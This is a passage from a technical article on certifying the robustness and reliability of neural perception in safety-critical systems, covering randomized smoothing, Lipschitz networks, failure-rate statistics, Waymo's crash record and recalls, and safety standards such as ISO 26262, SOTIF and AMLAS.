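We can work out exactly how much they can change. Suppose that $f$ gives its most common answer, A, on a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies, and the runner-up, B, on a share $p_B$. The worst case for A is the one in which A loses as much of its share as possible when the cloud moves. At any point $z$, the density of the new cloud divided by that of the old one is

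$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\delta \cdot (z - x)}{\sigma^2} - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

This ratio depends only on how far $z$ lies in the direction of $\delta$. A loses the most if $f$ answers A exactly where the ratio is lowest, which is everywhere behind a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. In that direction the noise follows an ordinary bell curve. Let $\Phi(t)$ be the share of a standard bell curve below $t$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ its inverse. The boundary then lies at a distance $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from $x$, and moving the cloud by $\delta$ brings its centre closer to the boundary by $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$. The same argument gives the most that B can gain. After the change,

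$$P(\text{A}) \ge \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right), \qquad P(\text{B}) \le \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

A stays ahead as long as the first bound is larger than the second, which is true whenever $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$ is less than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

$R$ is the certified radius. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this result in 2019. It does not depend on the internal structure of $f$, so it applies to a network of any size or design.

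### A radius of 1.16

Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5, $p_A$ is 0.99 and $p_B$ is 0.01. $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is about 2.33 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ about −2.33, so

$$R = 0.25 \times (2.33 + 2.33) \approx 1.16$$

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If an attacker changes them all equally, the guarantee covers a change of up to $1.16/\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 0.003$ in each value, about three-quarters of one grey level out of 255. Turning a single pixel from black to white takes a distance of 1.73, which exceeds the guaranteed 1.16.

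An attack on LLaVA that changes every value of such an image by 8/255 has a length of about 12.2, more than ten times the certified radius. The smoothing noise is larger still, with a standard deviation of about 128 grey levels. The classifier has to recognise the object in 99% of the noisy copies to guarantee its answer against a change of less than one grey level per value.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) states that useful certificates normally require training the network on noisy images, which can lower its accuracy on clean ones. The proof covers any purchased model, but without this training the certified radius may be close to zero.

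### Thousands of runs for one image

Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the software estimates it from a sample of noisy copies. It then replaces $p_A$ with a lower limit that is very likely to be below the true value. Because $p_B$ can't exceed $1 - p_A$, the radius becomes $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}$ of that lower limit. If all $n$ copies get the same answer, the limit at 99.9% confidence is $0.001^{1/n}$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, this caps the radius as follows.

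| Noisy copies, all with the same answer | Lower limit for $p_A$ | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |

Certification usually takes 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the network per image. SMIRK, the simulated emergency brake, processes ten images a second, so certifying each one would take 100,000 to a million runs a second.

Lin and colleagues propose running the network once and estimating the effect of the noise from how the network behaves very close to the image. On small devices such as a Raspberry Pi, this was up to 494 times as fast as ordinary smoothing. The method treats the network as approximately linear around the image, then approximates the resulting probabilities. Lin and colleagues argue that the certificates remain valid, but the guarantee now depends on how accurate both approximations are, and the linear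 one tends to be less accurate when the noise is large, as it often is in smoothing.

Even ordinary smoothing has a small chance of issuing a false certificate. At 99.9% confidence and ten images a second, that could happen as often as once every 100 seconds. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) argue in *LipNeXt* that this makes smoothing unsuitable where a guarantee must be absolute. The objection seems too strong for a car, because a false certificate is harmless unless someone also attacks that image, and other parts of the system can fail too. Also, when all the noisy copies of an image agree, reducing the chance of error from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of copies needed for the same radius. The amount of computation smoothing needs is the more serious obstacle.

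### Smoothing a vision-language model

Smoothing counts identical answers, but a vision-language model can word the same answer in many ways. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a second model to sort the answers into groups. The groups can be commands to a robot, answers with the same meaning, or "harmful" and "harmless". The usual proof then applies to the most common group.

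The second model can make mistakes. Suppose it puts a share $e$ of the answers in the wrong one of two groups, and $q$ is a lower limit for the share that it assigns to the winning group. The lower limit for the true share is

$$p = \frac{q - e}{1 - 2e}$$

If $q$ is above one half and $e$ is below one half, $p$ is at least $q$, so a developer can safely use $q$ without knowing the error rate. This assumes that mistakes are equally likely in both directions. If a second model sometimes labeled harmful answers harmless but never did the reverse, $q$ would be too high.

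Seferis and colleagues tested the method on LLaVA 1.6 with $\sigma = 0.5$. They paired harmful requests with images that an earlier team had altered to make models comply, then checked whether the method could certify that the model's response would stay harmless under further changes to the image. With 10,000 noisy copies, the average certified radius was similar to that of ordinary image classifiers. For at least one request, the model gave mostly harmful responses to the noisy images, so the method could not certify a harmless response.

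The team also derived how the average radius depends on the number of copies. Compared with unlimited copies, it is smaller by a factor of about

$$1 - 1.64\,\frac{z}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $z$ depends on the confidence level and is about 3.3 here. In the experiments, 100 copies gave roughly half the radius of 10,000, as the formula predicts. Because the copies don't depend on each other, the software can process many at once. On four data-centre processors, 100 copies took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took about 38. That may be fast enough to check a chatbot's reply, but a car at 70 km/h travels 54 metres in 2.8 seconds.

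### Networks with a built-in limit

A different approach is to build a network whose output can't change quickly. A function $f$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $K$ if

$$|f(x') - f(x)| \le K\,\lVert x' - x\rVert_2 \quad \text{for all } x, x'$$

Suppose a network gives a positive score for "pedestrian" and a negative one for "no pedestrian". If the score is 0.5 and $K$ is 1, no change shorter than 0.5 can reverse the sign. In general, the certified radius is $|f(x)|/K$. With more than two classes, the method compares the top class with each of the others and takes the smallest radius. Computing the certificate takes one run of the network and introduces no statistical error.

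A small enough $K$ is hard to find. Multiplying the layers' limits gives an upper limit for the whole network, but it can be far too high. Ten layers with a limit of 2 each give 1,024, which shrinks the radius in the example from 0.5 to about 0.0005, even if the network's output never changes that fast. Designers therefore use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Each such layer has a limit of exactly 1, so their product is also 1.

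Until recently these networks were small, mostly with 32 million parameters or fewer. Keeping the matrices orthogonal was expensive, because an ordinary training step makes them slightly non-orthogonal and earlier methods had to rebuild them. LipNeXt moves directly from one orthogonal matrix $X$ to another:

$$X \leftarrow X \exp(A) \approx X\left(I + A + \tfrac{1}{2}A^2\right)$$

where $A$ is a small matrix with $A^\top = -A$. The exact exponential of such a matrix is always orthogonal, and because the steps are small, the first few terms are accurate enough. The software removes the accumulated error once per pass through the training data.

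To combine information from neighbouring parts of a picture, LipNeXt shifts some of the features by one position. Transformers use attention for this, but attention has no simple Lipschitz limit. Hu and colleagues prove that, among the simple filters that process each feature separately, only shifts, with or without a change of sign, preserve all distances.

This choice affects whether gains from scale carry over from language to perception. Most foundation models are transformers, so a developer can't use this method to certify an existing one and would have to train a different kind of network from the start.

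### Certified accuracy at a billion parameters

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly with a certificate of at least the stated radius. The table compares Hu and colleagues' ImageNet results, in per cent, with those of two earlier Lipschitz networks. Hu and colleagues trained a separate LipNeXt model for each radius.

| Network | Parameters | Ordinary, trained for radius 36/255 | Certified at 36/255 | Ordinary, trained for radius 1 | Certified at 1 |
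|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6 | 35.0 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| BRONet, with generated images | 86 million | 52.3 | 40.7 | not reported | not reported |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0 | 41.2 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

At radius 1, the largest LipNeXt model scored about 8 points higher than LiResNet, with roughly 40 times as many parameters. At the smaller radius, it beat BRONet by only half a point, although BRONet was trained on extra computer-generated images and LipNeXt was not. Doubling LipNeXt from 1 to 2 billion parameters added about one point at each radius.

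These gains come from scale, and training was practical. Each pass through the training data took slightly less time for the 1-billion-parameter model than for an 86-million-parameter BRONet on the same type of machine. In smaller experiments with 400 of the ImageNet categories, widening the network raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding layers helped up to 64 layers, but not beyond that.

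Larger models also need more data. On CIFAR-10, going from 64 to 256 million parameters without generated images raised certified accuracy from 71.2% to 73.2% at radius 36/255 but lowered it from 45.9% to 43.3% at radius 108/255. With generated images, a further increase to 512 million parameters raised certified accuracy at every radius, reaching 55.8% at 108/255.

The guarantee comes with lower accuracy on unaltered images. The 2-billion-parameter models classified 41% or 57% of unaltered ImageNet pictures correctly, while DINOv2, which has no such guarantee, reached 86.6% with a trained classifier. The guarantee also covers only tiny changes. On a 224-by-224 image, a radius of 36/255 lets an attacker who spreads the change evenly alter each colour value by less than a tenth of a grey level.

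Results from attack tests and certificates are hard to compare. Bartoldson and colleagues measured 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against known attacks, with changes up to four times as long as the 108/255 radius used for LipNeXt's certificates. LipNeXt's certified accuracy of 55.8% will still hold for the same test images and radius if someone invents a better attack.

### Fog, wrong answers and unfamiliar objects

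Some real problems, such as rounding errors, are small enough that a certificate can guarantee they won't change the model's prediction. Rounding every value of a 224-by-224 image to the nearest of 256 levels moves the image by at most 0.76, which is within the radius of 1.16 from the earlier example. The guarantee would also cover an attack of that size on the camera's digital signal.

Fog changes an image far too much for the certificate to cover. If fog brightens every value by 20 levels, the image moves a distance of about 30, or 26 times the radius. The model may still classify the foggy image correctly, but the certificate gives no evidence that it will. The certificate doesn't cover a sticker on a road sign either, because the sticker changes a small area by a large amount. Researchers have extended smoothing to other measures of distance and to geometric changes, but Seferis and colleagues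 acknowledge that these methods can't cover every possible alteration.

A certificate can also apply to a wrong answer, such as a missed pedestrian. Certified accuracy avoids this problem on a labelled test set. On the road, the system can calculate a radius for each new frame, but without labels it can't check whether the certified answer is correct. Like ordinary accuracy, certified accuracy can fall under distribution shift.

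Smoothing abstains if no answer clearly wins more than half of the noisy copies, and a runtime monitor could treat this as a reason to slow the car down. But an unfamiliar object doesn't necessarily produce unstable answers. If a network labels an overturned trailer as open road in 99% of the noisy copies, the wrong label gets the same radius of 1.16 as a correct label that appears equally often.

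## How much evidence a low failure rate takes

A certificate can cover a wrong output, such as labeling an overturned trailer as open road, so a safety case also needs an estimate of how often the network is wrong in use. The direct way to estimate this is to run many tests and count the failures. When failures are rare, the tests may find none, and an engineer then has to work out how strongly that result supports a low failure rate.

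### The rule of three

Suppose a detector fails with the same unknown probability $p$ on every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. A mediocre detector can get through a short test by luck, so a clean result doesn't mean that $p$ is zero. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.00 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

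The last step uses the approximation $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$ for small $p$. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. Randomized smoothing uses the same reasoning, at a stricter confidence level, when all the noisy copies of an image get the same answer.

If a pedestrian detector makes no errors on 1,000 images, we can therefore conclude only that its error rate is probably below 0.3%. At ten independent frames a second, it would process 36,000 frames an hour, and a 0.3% error rate would produce about 108 errors.

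Each failure during the test raises the bound, to about 4.7/n after one failure, 7.8/n after three and 17/n after ten. Fixing the fault doesn't lower the bound to 3/n again, because the repaired detector is a different system, and a strict tester would restart the count from zero.

### Frames, encounters and accidents

Real frames are not independent. Two pictures taken a tenth of a second apart show nearly the same pedestrian in the same light, so a detector that gets one right will probably get the other right. Suppose each encounter with a pedestrian lasts five seconds and the detector gets either all 50 frames right or all of them wrong. Then 1,000 frames amount to only 20 trials, and if the detector passes them all, the upper bound on its failure rate is 14% of encounters.

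A single wrong frame also seldom causes an accident, because a car at 70 km/h travels only about two metres before the next image arrives and the detector gets another chance. If errors were independent and occurred in 0.3% of frames, the detector would miss a pedestrian five times in a row about twice in ten trillion attempts. If errors always persisted, that rate would be 0.3%. These answers differ by a factor of about ten billion, and a frame-by-frame error rate doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

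Counting encounters or miles is safer but leaves far fewer trials. SMIRK, the simulated emergency brake, detected the pedestrian at the first opportunity in all 25 test scenarios. Even if its developers had drawn those scenarios at random from real driving, the result would support only an upper bound of about 11% on the rate of late detection.

### Deaths per mile and failures per hour

Kalra and Paddock applied this calculation to whole vehicles in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have no higher a death rate, a developer would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

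That is the easiest case, because it assumes no deaths. A car exactly as safe as a human driver would have a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and one twice as safe would have a 22% chance. A single death would raise the distance needed to about 435 million miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the developer would have to observe about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

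Engineers often state targets per hour instead. The next table applies the rule of three to 100 vehicles that run without a break.

| Target failure rate | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 100 vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 30 hours |
| One in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 4 months |
| One in 10 million hours | 30 million | 34 years |
| One in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 3,400 years |

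The last row is close to what designers of aircraft controls have traditionally aimed for. If a system has separate channels that don't fail together, each channel can have a higher target failure rate.

### The limits of testing

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, is the classic argument that testing can't establish such low failure rates. They considered a program that receives ten inputs a second, as SMIRK does, and may fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour missions. Its probability of failure on each input can then be at most $2.78 \times 10^{-15}$. At that rate, the first failure would take about 10 billion hours of testing on average, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

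They also considered whether testers could save time by extrapolating. Software usually improves as programmers find and remove bugs, and a reliability growth model predicts the failure rate after the latest fix from the times between earlier failures. In one experiment, removing six bugs lowered a program's failure probability from 98% to 0.08% per input. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 bugs were removed. But the later bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding the last one alone would take 340,000 years. For the experiment's five other programs, it would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

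Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. A program that runs once a day and takes a tenth of a second to test would need about 1.3 years of testing. A shortage of images keeps neural networks from qualifying, even though a data centre can now process recorded images much faster than a car's camera produces them. A clean test at that target would need about $10^{15}$ independent images, each with a correct answer, which is nearly a billion times as many images as ImageNet's training set contains.

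The argument is about how much reliability anyone can demonstrate, and the software itself may be more reliable than that. In a passage that Butler and Finelli quote, Bev Littlewood points out that a program might fail only once in a billion hours, but nobody could confirm this in an acceptable time. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood concludes that people can scientifically justify claiming only relatively modest levels of reliability.

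Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues more optimistically that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they only follow a standard. This is compatible with the older argument, since the first two rows of the table are within reach of an ordinary test programme.

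### Prior evidence, simulation and milder events

Kalra and Paddock's calculation leaves out everything an engineer knows about the car before its first mile. A post on a system-safety mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, objects that nobody would develop a vehicle without many precautions, which already give some confidence. The more realistic question is how much confidence the driving adds.

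Bayesian statistics can express this. In a simple version, the earlier evidence counts as much as $b$ failure-free miles would. After $n$ real miles without a failure, the probability that the true rate $\lambda$ is above a limit $\lambda_0$ is

$$P(\lambda > \lambda_0) = e^{-(b+n)\lambda_0}$$

With no earlier evidence, $b$ is zero and the formula gives the 275 million miles again. A developer who starts out 90% confident that the car meets the human death rate needs only 64 million miles to reach 95% confidence, while one who starts at 50% needs 211 million. These reductions are valid only if the initial confidence is justified, and according to the post, strong claims remain hard to prove. Without a full specification to base that confidence on, the developers of a large pretrained network would have to rely much more on test scores, whose adequacy as evidence is in question.

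Simulation can supply more miles. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator that generates realistic traffic behaviour instead of replaying a fixed list of scenarios. In 936 hours of running time, it estimated that Autoware Universe, an open-source driving program, crashed about once every 240 miles, more than 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. A rate that high takes few miles to measure. Confirming a rate near the human one would take many more, and the simulator would have to produce rare situations about as often as they really occur. The test also left out perception, because the simulator gave the program the true positions of all surrounding objects and the state of the traffic lights. Testing a camera model this way would require simulated images that cause the same errors as real ones.

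A third way to get more data is to count milder events. Reported injuries were about 70 times as common as deaths in Kalra and Paddock's figures, so a few million miles without an injury could show that a driverless car injures people no more often than human drivers do. But half as many injuries would mean half as many deaths only if the ratio between the two stayed the same. It may not, because a machine may fail in different situations from a person.

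### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has the most useful road record because it publishes its mileage. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered 56.7 million miles with nobody behind the wheel. It divided crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026).

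Waymo has since applied the same methods to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. It takes the human crash rate from police records for the same areas, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The next table shows how many crashes human drivers would have had over that distance and how many Waymo had, regardless of fault. The counts are derived from Waymo's published percentages and differences, and the 95% intervals are calculated from those counts. The intervals reflect only chance in the number of Waymo crashes, not error in the human rate.

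| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

These reductions are too large to be luck, but it is hard to establish a fair human crash rate to compare them with. About a third of injury crashes with human drivers are never reported to the police. Waymo corrects for this in the first row, using a national estimate that may not fit each city. It does not correct the figures for airbags or serious injuries, where missing reports would make human drivers look safer than they are.

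An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, reached a similar result for injuries. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports that companies must file with the federal regulator and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. If chance variation in that count were the only source of error, the confidence interval for the reduction would be roughly 59% to 75%. For injury crashes the reduction was 81%.

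According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Other companies don't publish their mileage, so nobody outside them can calculate their crash rates.

Human drivers in new cars are a harder standard to beat, since those cars often have automatic braking and other aids. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for bodily injury than the newest human-driven cars. These reductions were only slightly smaller than those measured against all drivers.

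The record provides much weaker evidence about deaths, even though Waymo's fleet has driven almost exactly the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. If none of the three most serious crashes was fatal, the upper bound on the death rate would be about 1.1 per 100 million miles, the same as the national human rate in 2013. That comparison is rough because the national figure includes freeways and rural roads.

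### Recalls and investigations

Several recalls over the same period concern specific situations that Waymo's cars handled badly. In 2025 they repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. The school district in Austin documented 19 violations, including one while a student was crossing the street, and schools in Atlanta recorded six more. Waymo recalled over 3,000 vehicles in December 2025, after updating their software. But in November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, began investigating whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after it (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal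 agency, is investigating the same behaviour (Engadget, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, 2026).

Waymo also recalled vehicles over problems with flooding and roadworks. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) describes a recall of 3,791 vehicles that might slow down for a flooded road but not stop. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports at least 13 cases of cars driving onto closed freeways, which led to a recall of 3,871 vehicles. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026), California has barred Waymo from its freeways over such incidents, and the company has stopped using freeways nationwide. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane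 incidents.

In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle in Santa Monica. Waymo says the car detected the child immediately and braked from 17 to under 6 miles an hour before the impact, and that an attentive human would have hit the child at a higher speed. Federal investigators are still examining the case.

This evidence doesn't invalidate the crash statistics, because the two measure different things. A car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone doesn't add to the crash rate, however dangerous the manoeuvre was.

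### One perception model, one software version

A whole vehicle's crash rate is weak evidence about its perception model. Other sensors or cautious driving can make up for a pedestrian the model missed, and a car can also fail when its perception works. In the school bus cases, the fault was in a decision, according to Waymo's recall documents. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* (2025) explains that a car that had stopped for a bus could determine that it was in the bus's way and drive on. Waymo said the car's sensors for avoiding people were fully functional. A carmaker couldn't claim the fleet's record for a single network taken from a Waymo car.

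The record also combines many versions of the software. The school bus defect lasted eleven weeks, from the release of 20 August 2025 until that of 5 November. At its average pace in the first half of 2026, the fleet would drive about 43 million miles in that time. Human drivers would have around 160 injury crashes over that distance and Waymo about 29, so the company could soon tell if a new version injured people much more often. But 43 million miles without a death would only put an upper bound of 7 per 100 million miles on the death rate, and that bound is more than six times the human rate.

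Miles driven by older versions can help if the developer can argue that the new version is no worse, but that argument needs its own evidence. Waymo uses a safety framework and a safety case to decide whether each release is ready. It uses its crash record only afterwards, to check that this process works.

### Higher averages and rare, severe errors

Gains from scale usually appear as a higher average score, and a higher average doesn't guarantee fewer severe errors. If a fraction $f$ of situations is rare and dangerous, the overall error rate is

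$$E = (1-f)\,E_{\text{common}} + f\,E_{\text{rare}}$$

Suppose $f$ is one in a thousand. A model with an error rate of 5% in common situations and 20% in rare ones has an overall error rate of 5.0%. A second model, with 2% in common situations and 60% in rare ones, has an overall error rate of 2.1%. The second model's overall rate is less than half the first's, but it fails three times as often in the rare situations, where failure is most likely to kill someone.

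The evidence on whether real models behave like this is mixed. Miller and colleagues found a linear relationship between accuracy on ordinary data and accuracy on shifted data, which suggests that improvement tends to spread, though their tissue slides were an exception. In Wang and colleagues' leg-counting test, demonstrations made large models better on the unusual pictures but worse on the ordinary ones.

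Waymo's figures on severity are more encouraging. Compared with human drivers, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death. The reduction was 96% for injury crashes at intersections but only 48% for those in which one vehicle ran into the back of another, partly because a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind. Because these figures compare one complete system with people, they don't show what happens when a developer replaces a perception model with another that has a higher average score.

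The rule of three also applies to testing a rare condition directly. If the system detected a person in a wheelchair at dusk in all of 300 separate encounters, the upper bound on its miss rate in that condition would be 1%. If only one in a million encounters were of this kind, the engineer would need about 300 million random encounters to find 300 of them, so it makes sense to stage them or search for them. But that covers only one condition. Ten features of a scene with five values each give nearly ten million combinations, and testing each combination 300 times would take about three billion encounters.

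## What safety standards ask of learned perception

Nobody can test every combination of road conditions, so safety standards also regulate how engineers develop a product and what they must be able to explain about it. The older standards assume that people wrote the software to a specification. Standards bodies have since added documents for machine learning, but some of the new requirements are harder to meet with a large pretrained model than with SMIRK's small detector.

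### Requirements and lines of code

The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, from 2011. Its counterpart for road vehicles is ISO 26262, whose second edition appeared in 2018. Both rely on traceability. Engineers start from a hazard, derive requirements for the software, and write code and tests for each requirement. An assessor can then trace any piece of safety-critical code to the requirement it serves, and any requirement to its tests.

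Only some of the software in SMIRK, the simulated emergency brake, fits this scheme. The four-second limit on time to collision is coded as a comparison between two numbers, which an assessor can read. SMIRK must also identify pedestrians regardless of size or appearance, but no identifiable part of the detector's 7.5 million parameters implements that requirement. *Fighting AI with AI* (Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2025) describes the problem as a mismatch between requirements in ordinary language, such as "Always detect pedestrians", and a network that processes raw pixels.

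Code coverage, the usual measure of thorough testing, also fails for neural networks. Engineers measure how much of the code their tests run because untested code may hide a fault. But a neural network performs nearly the same multiplications and additions for every image, so a single test can run almost all of its code without showing whether the network works in fog or detects children.

Mavridou and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center note that DO-178 was not designed for neural networks but remains mandatory for the conventional safety-critical software around them. An aircraft that uses a neural network to find runways would therefore need DO-178 evidence for most of its software and a new kind of evidence for the network.

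### Hazards without a malfunction

ISO 26262 deals with hazards from malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. A detector can miss a pedestrian in a dark coat without any malfunction, even when the software correctly computes the output its weights determine. ISO 21448, which engineers often call SOTIF ("safety of the intended functionality"), covers hazards of this kind.

Under SOTIF, engineers test the product in known hazardous situations and search for unknown ones, adding any they find to the known list. If the remaining risk is too high, they change the product and repeat the process. They also have to estimate how likely the car is to meet a dangerous situation that nobody has found, which is hard for the same statistical reasons that limit all testing for rare failures.

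| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Conventional aircraft software | In use since 2011 |
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions in vehicle electronics and software | Second edition, 2018 |
| ISO 21448 (SOTIF) | Vehicle hazards without a malfunction | Full standard since 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Preliminary specification, 2024 |
| UL 4600 | Safety cases for autonomous products | Third edition, 2023 |
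| AMLAS | Safety cases for machine-learning components | University guidance, 2021 |
| EASA concept paper | Machine learning in aviation | Second issue, 2024, not binding |
| Joint SAE and EUROCAE standard | Development and certification of AI in aircraft | Still in preparation in November 2025 |

ISO/PAS 8800 adds AI-specific work, such as choosing and checking data, to the two older ISO standards. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a document ISO can issue faster than a full standard. UL 4600, an American standard, lists what a safety case for an autonomous product must address but leaves the choice of technology to the developer. EASA is the European Union's aviation safety agency, and SAE and EUROCAE are industry bodies that write aviation standards.

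### The United Nations rules on driverless vehicles

In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted worldwide rules for driverless vehicles in two legal forms, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26. Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement that lets manufacturers sell a vehicle from one member country in the others without further checks. Global Technical Regulation 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement with no such mutual recognition, and the countries that voted for it include the United States, Canada and China, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

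Reports differ on when the rules take effect. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gives a date about a month after adoption, while The Korea Herald quotes the secretary of the responsible working party as expecting January 2027. The later date is more plausible for Regulation 185, because new regulations under the 1958 agreement usually take effect more than six months after adoption.

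The rules centre on a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, contrasts with a single pass mark for performance. Manufacturers also need an audited safety management system that covers the vehicle's whole life, and must monitor the vehicle's performance on the road. Siddartha Khastgir, a specialist in safe autonomy, calls the regulation technology neutral in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). That approach does not rule out a foundation model, as long as the manufacturer can supply the evidence.

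These rules don't cover driver aids such as SMIRK, and a separate regulation, No. 152, covers automatic emergency braking. The details of the rules are still unfinished. GlobalAutoRegs, a register of UN papers on vehicle regulation, lists a guidance document due for adoption in March 2027 and a second phase of work that should produce draft amendments by January 2029. In the United States, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and plans to take comments until July 2027.

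### Six stages and eight simulated people

AMLAS, from the University of York, is a method for building a safety case for a machine-learning component. Engineers go through six stages:

1. They define what the component does in the larger system.
2. They set its safety requirements.
3. They specify and collect the data.
4. They train the model.
5. They verify it on data that had no influence on training.
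6. They test it inside the complete system.

Each stage of the method ends with a written argument. Borg and colleagues applied it to SMIRK's pedestrian recognition, providing a concrete example of what the method requires.

The data had to be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. To be relevant, an image had to show a road within SMIRK's narrow operational design domain from the car's point of view. To be complete, the data had to include pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 100 metres, at all angles, and at speeds up to 15 km/h. Balance concerned gender and age. Accuracy required, among other things, that the box marking a pedestrian be at most 10% larger than necessary in any dimension.

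The developers could generate such data as needed in a simulator. They had eight human figures cross the road or walk along it in 616 scenarios each, and five plain shapes cross it in 20 scenarios each. They trained the detector on three of the figures and the cylinder, and used two other figures for their own tests. The remaining three figures, a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker, appeared only in the verification data. Engineers who had not helped develop the model did the verification.

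The table gives the results on the verification data. The guard is the second network, which rejects detections that don't resemble the training images.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a correctly detected pedestrian, within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Images with a missed pedestrian, within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image, within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
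| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The first row understates the detector's performance because the percentages include about 5,900 images with no correctly detected or missed pedestrian. Without those images, the detector found 99.9% of pedestrians on its own and 98.0% with the guard.

The detector alone produces too many false detections, so the safety case depends on the guard. But even with the guard, the system fails the requirement in the last row. Borg and colleagues conclude that it passes, because their results table uses a limit of 3%, but the requirement allows more than one miss in at most 1% of runs. An assessor would have to resolve this discrepancy before accepting the safety case, whichever limit the developers intended.

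Results for other requirements were well within the limits. The largest error in a pedestrian's position was 12.8 centimetres, against a limit of 50. To test the complete system, the developers reduced 2,430 possible combinations of conditions to 25 scenarios that together include every pair of conditions. These scenarios can reveal failures that depend on two conditions but can miss those that depend on three.

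### The construction worker and the guard

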